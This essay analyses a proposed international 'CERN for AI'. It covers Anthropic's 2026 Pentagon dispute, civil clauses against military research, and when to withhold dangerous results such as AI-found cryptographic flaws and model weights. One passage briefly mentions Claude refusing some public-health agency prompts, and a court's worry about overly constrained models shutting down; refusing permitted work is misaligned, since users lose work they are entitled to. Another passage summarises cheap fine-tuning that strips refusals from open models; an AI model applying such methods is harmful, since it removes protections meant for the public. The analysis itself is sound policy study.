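On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

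On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way under the second law, by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, gives the majority's test as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deception by hostile actors. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing to enforce a contract term that the Pentagon considered unreasonable.

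Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, in the majority opinion, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The worry has some basis, since a model can refuse a request because of its training, without anyone interfering from outside, and in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US public health agency. But the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and the two disputed limits were contract terms, which don't make software stop working. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted a month earlier.

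Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expected the full court to rehear it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the court does so, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain. Under Lin's decision, the Pentagon still cannot impose the wider boycott on contractors, and other agencies cannot enforce Trump's ban.

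Anthropic kept both limits, but it told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. Its refusal may have changed little about what the Pentagon could do. xAI quickly agreed to supply its Grok model without restrictions, according to Lawfare, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified work the day after the designation.

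OpenAI said its deal had red lines much like Anthropic's, but the published contract was weaker. It restricted autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control, so Hegseth could loosen part of the restriction by changing that policy.

Claude was hard to remove. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* cites several accounts that it was still US Central Command's main AI tool during the strikes on Iran in March 2026. It ran inside Palantir's Maven platform, which grew out of the programme that Google's employees had protested against. This use would not necessarily break either limit if humans decided whom to attack.

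An institution that refused all military work would avoid part of Anthropic's trouble, because it would have no Pentagon contract to lose and the military could not complain of relying on it. But Hegseth's other measures could still affect a civilian institution. A boycott by military contractors would endanger any laboratory that rented its computers from Amazon or Microsoft, and a government that considers a model essential may try to compel its developer to supply it. International organisations usually have legal immunities that would make compulsion harder, which is one good reason to found an AI institution by treaty.

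### The case for letting go

Many people who want to relax civil clauses are responding to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. European governments have been raising military spending ever since, and Germany's defence minister said in 2024 that the country should be ready for war by 2029. A state that expects an attack needs better drones, sensors and software, and some of the people who could improve them work in institutions that have promised not to do military work. If they all keep the promise, soldiers will fight with worse equipment and some will die because of it. The promise doesn't bind the aggressor's scientists. A laboratory that refuses to help with defence is still protected by the army that others equip, so its refusal looks more like leaving the unpleasant work to somebody else than like making peace.

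Germany's history strengthens this argument there, because the Allies demanded the first civil clauses when the country had just attacked its neighbours. Helping a democracy defend itself, or helping Ukraine, is different from helping an aggressor, and a rule that forbids both treats them as morally equal.

Separating civilian and military research can also waste public money, because a defence ministry may spend millions on a problem that a civilian group has already solved. In 2024, Germany's Expert Commission for Research and Innovation proposed ending the strict separation so that each side could draw on the other's work. Jürgen Scheffran, a Hamburg researcher who defends civil clauses, replies that supporters of military research have exaggerated its civilian benefits and that products made for one purpose rarely suit the other. He is probably right about finished products, but general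 methods, such as ways to train an AI model more cheaply, are largely useful for both.

Voters elect governments to decide on defence, and public research institutions spend voters' money. So it isn't obvious why a university senate or a laboratory's staff should be able to withhold publicly funded knowledge from an elected government.

### The case for holding on

Defenders of civil clauses can accept much of this and still object to its conclusion, because a civil clause can keep military research out of one institution while the country does it elsewhere. Germany already does some at institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, and Glazov suggests that any expansion should go to dedicated sites away from city centres, with proper security.

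A laboratory that mixes military and civilian work also has to control who enters and what they publish, and foreign partners become reluctant to invest. Russia paid about 27 per cent of the construction costs of European XFEL, the X-ray laser near Hamburg, and Glazov doubts that other countries would contribute that much to a site that also did military work. He adds that many physicists chose their field because it was not military, so they would have to work against their principles or leave. The war has since made Russian money for a German laboratory a less attractive example, but his point about foreign funding also applies to friendlier partners.

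Another worry is that military money would displace civilian money, a possibility the German university rectors' conference has criticised. An association of German-speaking disarmament researchers, quoted by Altmann and colleagues, adds that without civil clauses each scientist has to refuse military work individually, at a time when such work increasingly helps them win grants and advance their careers. Refusing is hard for a young researcher on a two-year contract. A civil clause lets the institution refuse military work for everyone, including those who would have liked to do it.

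The need for defence is a good reason to do military research somewhere, and the present danger to Europe makes it a stronger reason than it was ten years ago. It is a much weaker reason to convert any particular civilian institution, unless that institution has something nobody else can supply. European armies can now buy AI from companies such as Mistral, so a civilian AI institution would deprive them of little by refusing military work. But if it built better models than the companies could, its members would have their strongest reason to abandon its non-military rule.

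### Would a treaty hold better?

The table compares the commitments by how easily somebody could loosen them.

| Commitment | Who could loosen it | Pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESA's Convention | All member states together | Rearmament | Same text, new defence programme in 2025 |
| Horizon Europe's civil limit | EU Parliament and a majority of governments | Rearmament | Commission proposed a dual-use successor |
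| Flemish funding rules | The Flemish government | Defence money, changed opinion | Relaxed in 2018 and again later |
| German civil clauses | The institution or its state parliament | Rearmament | Many remain, Bavaria excludes them |
| DESY's guiding principles | The laboratory and its funders | Its own directorate's doubts | Undecided in 2025 |
| Science Council of Japan's statements | The Council | Defence ministry grants | Reaffirmed in 2017 |
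| OpenAI's and Google's policies | Management | Contracts and rivals | Removed in 2024 and 2025 |
| Anthropic's two limits | Management | Ultimatum and blacklisting | Kept, at high cost |

Treaty wording seems to last longest, though ESA is the only treaty body in the table, and one case can't establish much. The bottom rows show that willingness also matters. Anthropic could have dropped its limits quickly and faced the harshest pressure of any case in the table, yet it kept them because its leaders wanted to. The Japanese scientists held to their statements for a similar reason. Such willingness is less dependable over seventy years, because the governments and managers who made the original promise will all eventually be replaced.

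Requiring unanimity for amendments is therefore probably the best way to protect the text of a non-military commitment. But it is poor protection against reinterpretation, and may even encourage it. If most members want defence work and one would veto an amendment, the majority has a strong incentive to argue that the existing text already permits it. Reinterpretation needs no ratification or parliamentary debate, and no government has to admit to giving up a principle. A member that objected at CERN would have to persuade a Council of delegates from the same governments, or sue its partners over a research programme, which few governments would do.

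Objections are rarer still because most ESA programmes are optional. A member that dislikes one can decline to pay for it while other members go ahead, so it has much less reason to object.

In an AI institution, the move toward military work would probably start with something hard to oppose, such as a tool for protecting hospitals from hackers. Members might then extend it to the defence ministry's networks, arguing that an attack on those would harm civilians too. After a few years the institution would have a military customer, even though its treaty had not changed.

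Founders could make this harder. They could ban "military" work instead of requiring "peaceful" work, and state in the treaty that defensive work counts as military. They could require the same unanimity for an official interpretation as for an amendment, and avoid OpenAI's mistake of tying a limit to rules that the customer controls. But these provisions would make the treaty less flexible. If a member under attack asked for help that the institution could give in a week, a single distant government could insist that the treaty forbade it. Members who expected to face that situation might refuse to sign, or might sign and then build a military laboratory next door that hired the first one's staff.

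## Which AI results are dangerous to publish, and does withholding them help?

CERN has hardly ever had to ask whether a physics result was too dangerous to publish, because its founders kept fission out of the laboratory. An AI institution would face that question regularly. Some of its findings would be hazardous results, whose release could help criminals as well as armies cause serious harm. But publication also helps people repair software, develop vaccines and check other researchers' claims, and withholding a result does little good if others are about to discover it.

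### How true information causes harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition is broad enough to include film spoilers and a holiday photo that lets a burglar know a house is empty. Bostrom catalogued these harms without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, so the label alone is no reason to keep anything secret.

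Most of the research results that are dangerous to publish are what Nick Bostrom calls enemy hazards, because they make an adversary stronger. A data hazard does this through specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea from which a well-prepared reader can work out the details. Sometimes it is enough to show that something is possible. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many known ideas is the most useful for doing harm.

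These differences matter to an editor who wants to make a paper safe by cutting it. Removing the methods section withholds the data but still reveals the idea. If a laboratory announces only that its model has found a weakness in a widely used cipher, every rival learns that one exists. Attention hazards are especially awkward for safety researchers, because a careful ranking of the worst uses of a model also helps someone choosing among them.

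Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable.

### Does a publication help attackers or defenders more?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose weighing a publication's harm against its protection by asking how much it would add to what attackers and defenders could do without it.

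How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The best-equipped attackers may gain little, because they could make the discovery themselves, and the least capable may not understand the paper. Attackers in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", gain most because they can apply the result but could not have discovered it. A new idea is most useful to strong teams that had narrowly missed it, code helps weaker teams, and model weights help anyone who couldn't afford to train the model.

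How much publication helps defenders depends mainly on whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to spread. Nuclear weapons research is the clearest case of knowledge that favours attackers, because a centrifuge blueprint helps a country enrich uranium for a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours build better shelters.

Researchers often excuse publishing risky work by saying that somebody else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because, if everyone in a field uses it, the field will publish things that most of its members would rather have kept back. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. This is good advice for people who can influence the field, but it is harder to follow for a laboratory whose rivals will soon publish anyway. An institution backed by dozens of governments would have a better chance than most of setting a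 norm.

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only how publication affects deliberate misuse. They leave out its effects on economic growth, scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories, so a result could fail their test and still deserve publication.

### Software flaws, biology, training methods and weights

The case for disclosure is strongest for software flaws. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Security researchers therefore usually tell the software's maker first and the public later, a practice known as responsible or coordinated disclosure.

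The practice works only if the people repairing flaws can keep up. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), language models were finding so many bugs that the people who confirm and repair them were struggling. The next month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some flaws are also slow to repair however hard people work. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Flaws in a hospital scanner's hardware are likewise slower to repair than flaws in a web browser.

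Defences against biological threats are often slow to develop and sometimes unavailable. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that HIV still had no vaccine decades after its discovery. Publishing a way to make a pathogen more dangerous therefore tends to help attackers, unless a treatment can follow quickly. The few people who need such findings for defence, like vaccine developers, can receive them privately.

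An AI institution would test whether models help with dangerous biology more often than it would make biological discoveries. It could usually publish a model's score and a general description of the test while withholding the questions and the model's answers. A would-be attacker could still use the score to choose a model, which is a good reason to run the test before releasing the model.

Training methods are harder to classify because they don't lead to any particular attack. They help hospitals, fraudsters and armies, and they can't be patched like a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe think few groups outside AI research could come up with the insights in a good paper, but many could use it to build a model, so publication does spread capabilities. Yet withholding a training method works poorly, because it may fit on a page and engineers who change jobs take it with them. An institution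 that withheld every method with a conceivable misuse would publish almost nothing about AI. It would probably do better to publish methods by default and withhold those mainly useful for causing harm, such as methods for stripping out a model's safeguards.

Model weights combine the worst features of the other kinds of result, because people with little expertise can use them and nobody can fix every copy.

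Defending against the misuse of a model often means changing how people behave rather than fixing code. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects fakes helps somewhat, but attackers can use a published detector for practice. When the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, filtered its output with a detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect. For these reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

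### An illustration: how many months does secrecy save?

Suppose an institution finds a flaw in widely used software, and repairing it takes *R* months. If the institution publishes the flaw immediately, attackers can exploit it for those *R* months.

If the institution tells only the repairers, users are safe until somebody else finds the flaw. Suppose that other people rediscover it at a constant rate of λ a month. The chance that somebody has found it after *t* months is then 1 − e^(−λt). Adding up this chance over the repair period gives the average number of months for which users are exposed:

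*R* − (1 − e^(−λR))/λ

| Repair time | Exposure if published at once | Exposure if only repairers know, λ = 0.05 | Exposure if only repairers know, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 0.2 months | 1.4 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 3 months | 10 months |
| 60 months | 60 months | 41 months | 58 months |

If a repair takes 12 months, secrecy removes three quarters of the exposure when the monthly rediscovery rate, λ, is 0.05, but only a sixth when it is 0.5. For a repair time of R months, secrecy shortens the exposure by (1 − e^(−λR))/λ months. This can never exceed 1/λ, the average time to rediscovery, so however slow the repair, secrecy saves at most 20 months at the lower rate and two at the higher.

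Before AI could search for flaws, rediscovery seems to have been slower than either rate. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated that outsiders found about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year, which gives a λ of roughly 0.005. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent, which still gives a λ below 0.02. Keeping flaws secret during repair was therefore well worthwhile. It is unclear how much AI has raised the rate, but several laboratories might now find the same flaw in the same month after people had overlooked it for twenty years.

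The model also depends on other assumptions:

- Everyone who rediscovers the flaw attacks with it. If half of them quietly report it instead, the effective λ is halved.
- The repairers never leak. A leak has the same effect as a rediscovery, so a leak rate of 0.05 on top of a λ of 0.05 raises the 12-month exposure from about three months to five.
- Publicity doesn't speed up the repair. If it does, publishing may be better. At λ = 0.5 publication would only have to shorten a 12-month repair to less than 10 months, while at λ = 0.05 it would have to shorten it to less than three.
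- Users can't protect themselves before the repair. If they can switch off the faulty product, they would want to know immediately.
- Every month of exposure does the same harm, and nobody had found the flaw before the institution did.

The model fails for weights because no repair follows their release. *R* is infinite, so users are exposed forever under both policies, and comparing the totals is meaningless. Withholding weights still delays that exposure until another developer releases an equally capable model. The timing of that release depends on the decisions of a few rich developers rather than on chance discovery at a steady rate, and those developers may base their decisions partly on what the institution does.

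### Fission, 1939–40

Lew Kowarski, who later helped to found CERN and wrote its early history, supported publication in the first major argument about withholding physics results. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues abroad not to publish whether fission released spare neutrons, which a chain reaction would need. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which included Kowarski, refused, and that was enough to defeat Szilard's plan. The team reported in March that fission did release spare neutrons, and in April estimated more than three for each fission. Days later two Hamburg physicists wrote to the German War Office about a possible nuclear explosive.

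The second attempt went better, because by 1940 the war had begun. Gregory Breit organised a voluntary scheme in which American journals sent papers on fission to a committee of scientists. If the committee thought a paper was sensitive, the journal recorded the date it had arrived and held it until after the war, so the authors kept the credit. An important paper on neptunium still appeared in June 1940, and the British protested. But the papers on the discovery of plutonium were not published until 1946.

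Szilard also persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite absorbed few neutrons and would suit a reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was less pure, found that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them down.

The silence was itself a clue, as Bostrom would have predicted. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading fission physicists had stopped publishing in Western journals. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies had already reported the British project, so Flyorov's letter probably wasn't decisive. The restraint that physicists had begun voluntarily also outlasted the war, becoming the system of government secrecy that dismayed Edoardo Amaldi when he visited America in 1946.

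### The NSA's review of cryptography papers, from 1981

In the 1970s university researchers began to publish serious work on encryption, which until then had been mostly a government subject. This worried the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and the researchers could refuse. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented.

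The NSA rarely objected to the papers it reviewed, and academic cryptography kept growing in public, producing much of the encryption that protects the internet. The review also couldn't stop someone determined to publish. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but somebody gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

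Cryptography also offers two examples of how long a secret can last. A mathematician at Britain's GCHQ devised a form of public-key encryption in 1973, and American academics published essentially the same system four years later. By 1974, IBM researchers had discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, which they kept secret at the NSA's request, and academics didn't publish it until around 1990. Two cases are too few to show how quickly secret discoveries are usually repeated, and nobody outside the Soviet Union knew what its codebreakers had found in the meantime. Both cases also date from before AI could help people search for such discoveries.

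### The influenza papers of 2011–12

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. In December the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The next month influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year.

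The American board reversed its advice on publication in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full by June. Nobody had set up a way to give the withheld details to the health officials and scientists who needed them, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. A World Health Organization meeting in February had favoured full publication after a delay. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he could send his paper to the journal.

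The board had joined the discussion after the experiments were over, when the only choices left were about publication. The fission committee had more success because it had a common enemy, few laboratories to deal with and a way to preserve authors' credit. An AI institution would have a common enemy only in a crisis, and the advantage of dealing with few laboratories may already be disappearing. But it could easily copy Breit's practice of recording the date of a discovery. It could also decide before an experiment begins who will receive the result if it proves dangerous.

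### HAWK and the lattice papers

The most recent test of these ideas came in cryptography, where AI began to find mathematical weaknesses that human experts had missed. Much of the internet relies on RSA, elliptic-curve cryptography and other older methods that a large quantum computer could break. Governments and companies are replacing them with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand one. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes proposed designs so that experts can try to break them before it adopts any.

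One of these designs was HAWK, a digital signature method, which computers use to check who sent a message. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with a researcher who was not a specialist in the subject, found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected computation needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

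Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its findings in June 2026 and published them on 28 July. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. This was an easy case because nobody was using HAWK, so there was nothing to repair. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", since the world was still choosing its new standards (quoted in Willison, 2026).

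Openness also let outsiders check the work. Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that an attack that runs in a few hours is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A subtler improvement is much harder to check. Anthropic also published one of these, a faster attack on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was right. If a laboratory keeps such a result secret, its own staff may be the only people who check it.

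On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the grids of points in many dimensions on which several post-quantum systems rely. Two weeks earlier it had shown the results to outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), who published their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day as the papers. The most important finding was a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, the type that underlies NIST's current standards. Because of this attack, the security of these systems would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed if engineers scaled them up in a certain way.

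For now the attack is useless in practice. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and earlier attacks that needed far fewer were already impractical. CIRG nevertheless expected improvements soon. Publication gave attackers a research topic and defenders a reason to take precautions, such as choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining systems based on different mathematics.

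The review group also urged AI laboratories to share which systems had resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each. Failed attacks are some of the safest security results to publish, because defenders learn which systems to trust and attackers learn little more than which ones to avoid. A policy of publishing nothing about code-breaking would withhold these results along with the dangerous ones.

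### The weaknesses that nobody has published

The findings announced in December 2026 were more dangerous, because they affected encryption in use. On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, after AI companies privately reported discoveries about existing systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the advisory and Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed. Prince told people to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" was affected.

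Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public. The companies restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses. They were also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

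This looks like the illustration with a long repair time, since banks, browsers and governments all have to replace their encryption. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, which suggests that rediscovery could be quick, although they didn't say the weaknesses were the same. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that were the average time to rediscovery, secrecy could gain three months at most. The gap between models doesn't measure how quickly weaknesses are rediscovered, but it gives an idea of how little time there may be.

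The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Even a complete switch to new encryption would not protect what they have already copied, so keeping the decryption method secret would only delay when they can read it.

The warning was also an attention hazard, because it alerted codebreakers that RSA or elliptic curves might be worth a closer look and that a machine had recently found something there. The government could hardly have avoided this, since few organisations would replace their encryption over an unspecified worry. Issuing the warning was probably the right decision, but a laboratory that announces a method's existence reveals part of the secret even if it withholds the method itself.

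### Withholding results or stopping the research

As well as asking for secrecy, the NSA reportedly asked companies to pause research. The unnamed sources cited by Geo News said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at its request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says it is unclear whether all the companies complied, and the joint statement of 5 December does not mention a pause. The agency was reportedly also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial customers could do.

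VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. Bostrom argues for this kind of caution in general, because research creates knowledge that an enemy may obtain, so that "we battle our own inventions". Withholding a result protects against theft less well than never producing it, because a spy can still copy what a laboratory keeps secret.

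In the week of the warning, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, argued against slowing research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, especially when people need time to repair a system, but distinguishes caution about publishing from slowing discovery. She argues that cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

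Her argument is persuasive in the long run, because the replacements for today's encryption already exist and defenders need to know which of them will withstand AI. It is weaker against a short pause. If companies need six months to move their most important systems to the new encryption, and a theft would give an adversary the attack in the meantime, waiting could be worth it.

But the pause would have to stay short. One of Reuters' sources said it had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, most of a 90-day lead. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The United States tried to control encryption in the 1990s and failed.

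Who should decide what to withhold is a separate problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. The government does know more than a company about which systems are vital and which adversaries are close. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so if it saw every weakness first, it would sometimes have a reason to exploit one before anyone fixed it.

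This would be worse than a delay in publishing for an institution with CERN's rules. An obligation to show results to the NSA first would also strain the rule against military work, because the NSA is part of the US Defense Department. An international staff could not easily work under national clearances either. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers' work might be classified, so that they could no longer read it themselves.

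### Open weights and tiered release

A laboratory that finds a software flaw can tell the company and publish the flaw after it is repaired, but there is no equivalent for a model's weights. It can instead use tiered release, giving different groups different access to the model and widening that access as evidence accumulates. OpenAI tried an early version in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text. It held back the largest set of weights for fear of mass-produced fake news, and two master's students soon published a replica.

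Structured access gives developers more control. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities at first to trusted testers. This gives testers who repair software a head start over attackers. The method depends on choosing testers well and preventing theft of the weights. It can't work with open weights, because anyone who downloads a model gets all its abilities at once.

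Safeguards trained into an open model offer little protection. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed nearly all of a large Meta model's refusals by retraining it for less than $200. That model is very weak by today's standards, but anyone with a newer model's weights can still retrain it.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats from the data for a fairly small model. Filtering didn't harm the model's other abilities, and the model resisted further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. But it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so a model with a search tool would be less safe. Filtering is also much harder to apply to hacking, because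 a model can be a good office assistant without knowing most of virology but can't program well without being able to find mistakes in code.

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tested them by deliberately retraining them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that the retrained models were still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 and added little to what other open models could do. This is a sensible test for a release that nobody can reverse. But the comparison with other open models relies on reasoning that Shevlane and Dafoe reject. If each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, the models still become very dangerous over time. People also keep finding better tools and training methods for old weights, so a model may become more capable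 after it has passed the test.

Open weights also have security benefits. A hospital can search its own software for flaws without sending the code to a foreign company, and researchers can examine a model's internal workings instead of relying on what its developer chooses to reveal. Most defenders, like most attackers, can't afford to train a frontier model themselves. And if an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another does little to stop attackers.

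The case for withholding is therefore strongest for the most capable models and weakens as open ones catch up. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the strongest closed ones, so what a closed laboratory holds back today will probably be available to everyone before long. Withholding weights gives people those months to repair their systems, but it won't make a hospital safer if it still hasn't installed its updates by then.

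## Can an institution keep one rule without the other?

An AI institution that withholds a dangerous model gives people time to repair their systems, but it also gives up publication, the easiest way to prove that it isn't working for an army. CERN has never had to make this choice, because in particle physics the rule against military work and the rule for open publication support each other.

Albert Picot's "glass house" argument works at CERN because outsiders know roughly what to expect from the laboratory. Its accelerators are enormous, and thousands of visiting physicists need papers for their careers. If a detector ran for years without producing papers, those physicists would be the first to complain. The non-military rule also makes publishing easier, because no customer is paying for secrecy. Publication gives armies less reason to want control of CERN, since they can read its physics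 for free.

In AI, the two rules work against each other. If an institution publishes a frontier model's weights, any army can use them without the institution breaking its rule against military work. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), which argues for public funding of open models, describes weights alone as "inert" without the means to run them. But this requirement holds back a militia much more than a medium-sized state with a data centre, which can run a frontier model but could not have trained one.

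If the institution withholds the weights, it will have something its members' rivals lack, and its members' armies will want it for that reason. Outsiders can't tell whether the institution is keeping its rule against military work, because a data centre that trains a model for hospitals looks the same to them as one that trains a model for missile crews. A cautious outside government therefore has to plan as if the institution were breaking the rule.

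### Four meanings of "CERN for AI"

How badly the rules conflict depends on what the institution is supposed to do. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI", according to a reply to a comment on the blog post *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. The reply was second-hand and its writer drafted it with an AI model, but the four meanings it lists are plausible:

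- a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories
- an international safety institute that tests models
- a way to secure computing power for Europe
- a joint project to build frontier models

A safety institute would have to keep some of its tests secret, but it would own little that an army could use. An organisation that only provided computing power would have few results of its own, so the rules would matter mostly for its users. The two rules conflict most in a joint project that builds frontier models.

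In EMBL's *A European strategy for AI in science* (2025), Europe's intergovernmental research organisations, including CERN, offer their expertise and governance models as a foundation. Their proposal builds on RAISE, the European Commission's proposed shared resource for AI in science. Any part of RAISE that Horizon Europe funds must be limited to civil applications, but only until that programme ends in 2027.

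In European politics, the idea of a CERN for AI is mostly about industrial policy and independence from foreign suppliers. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* associates this version with the Commission's president, the Centre for Future Generations and a project called the Frontier AI Initiative. That motive is a weak basis for a non-military rule, because a government that wants to stop depending on American AI probably wants its army to stop depending on it too.

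### Closed and civilian

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has a detailed plan for a civilian institution that would keep its strongest models closed. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a growing coalition of companies and countries that would first build very secure chips and data centres. It would then agree on how to make advanced AI safe, build AI well beyond human level, and share the benefits with the world.

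The plan requires model weights to be protected at SL5, the highest level on a scale devised by RAND. The scale starts at SL1 and grades an AI developer's defences by the attackers they can probably stop. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues summarise it as follows.

| Security level | Attackers the defences can probably stop | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
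| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading hacking organisations | $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable organisations | $1 billion |

Brundage also suggests dividing knowledge of the training methods among teams, so that a single leaker or defector could do only limited damage. He would try this on a small scale first, because too much division might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. He relies on staff to expose any false claims by the leadership about who can use the technology, but a researcher who knows only how one team prepares its data can't tell whether another team is working for an army.

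A project can keep its model weights secret and still be open in other ways. Brundage thinks too much secrecy would deprive the project of outside criticism and make competitors more nervous. He would let outside scientists study the most capable models on site or through specially designed interfaces. Later, the project could offer remote access around the world and publish the weights of weaker models.

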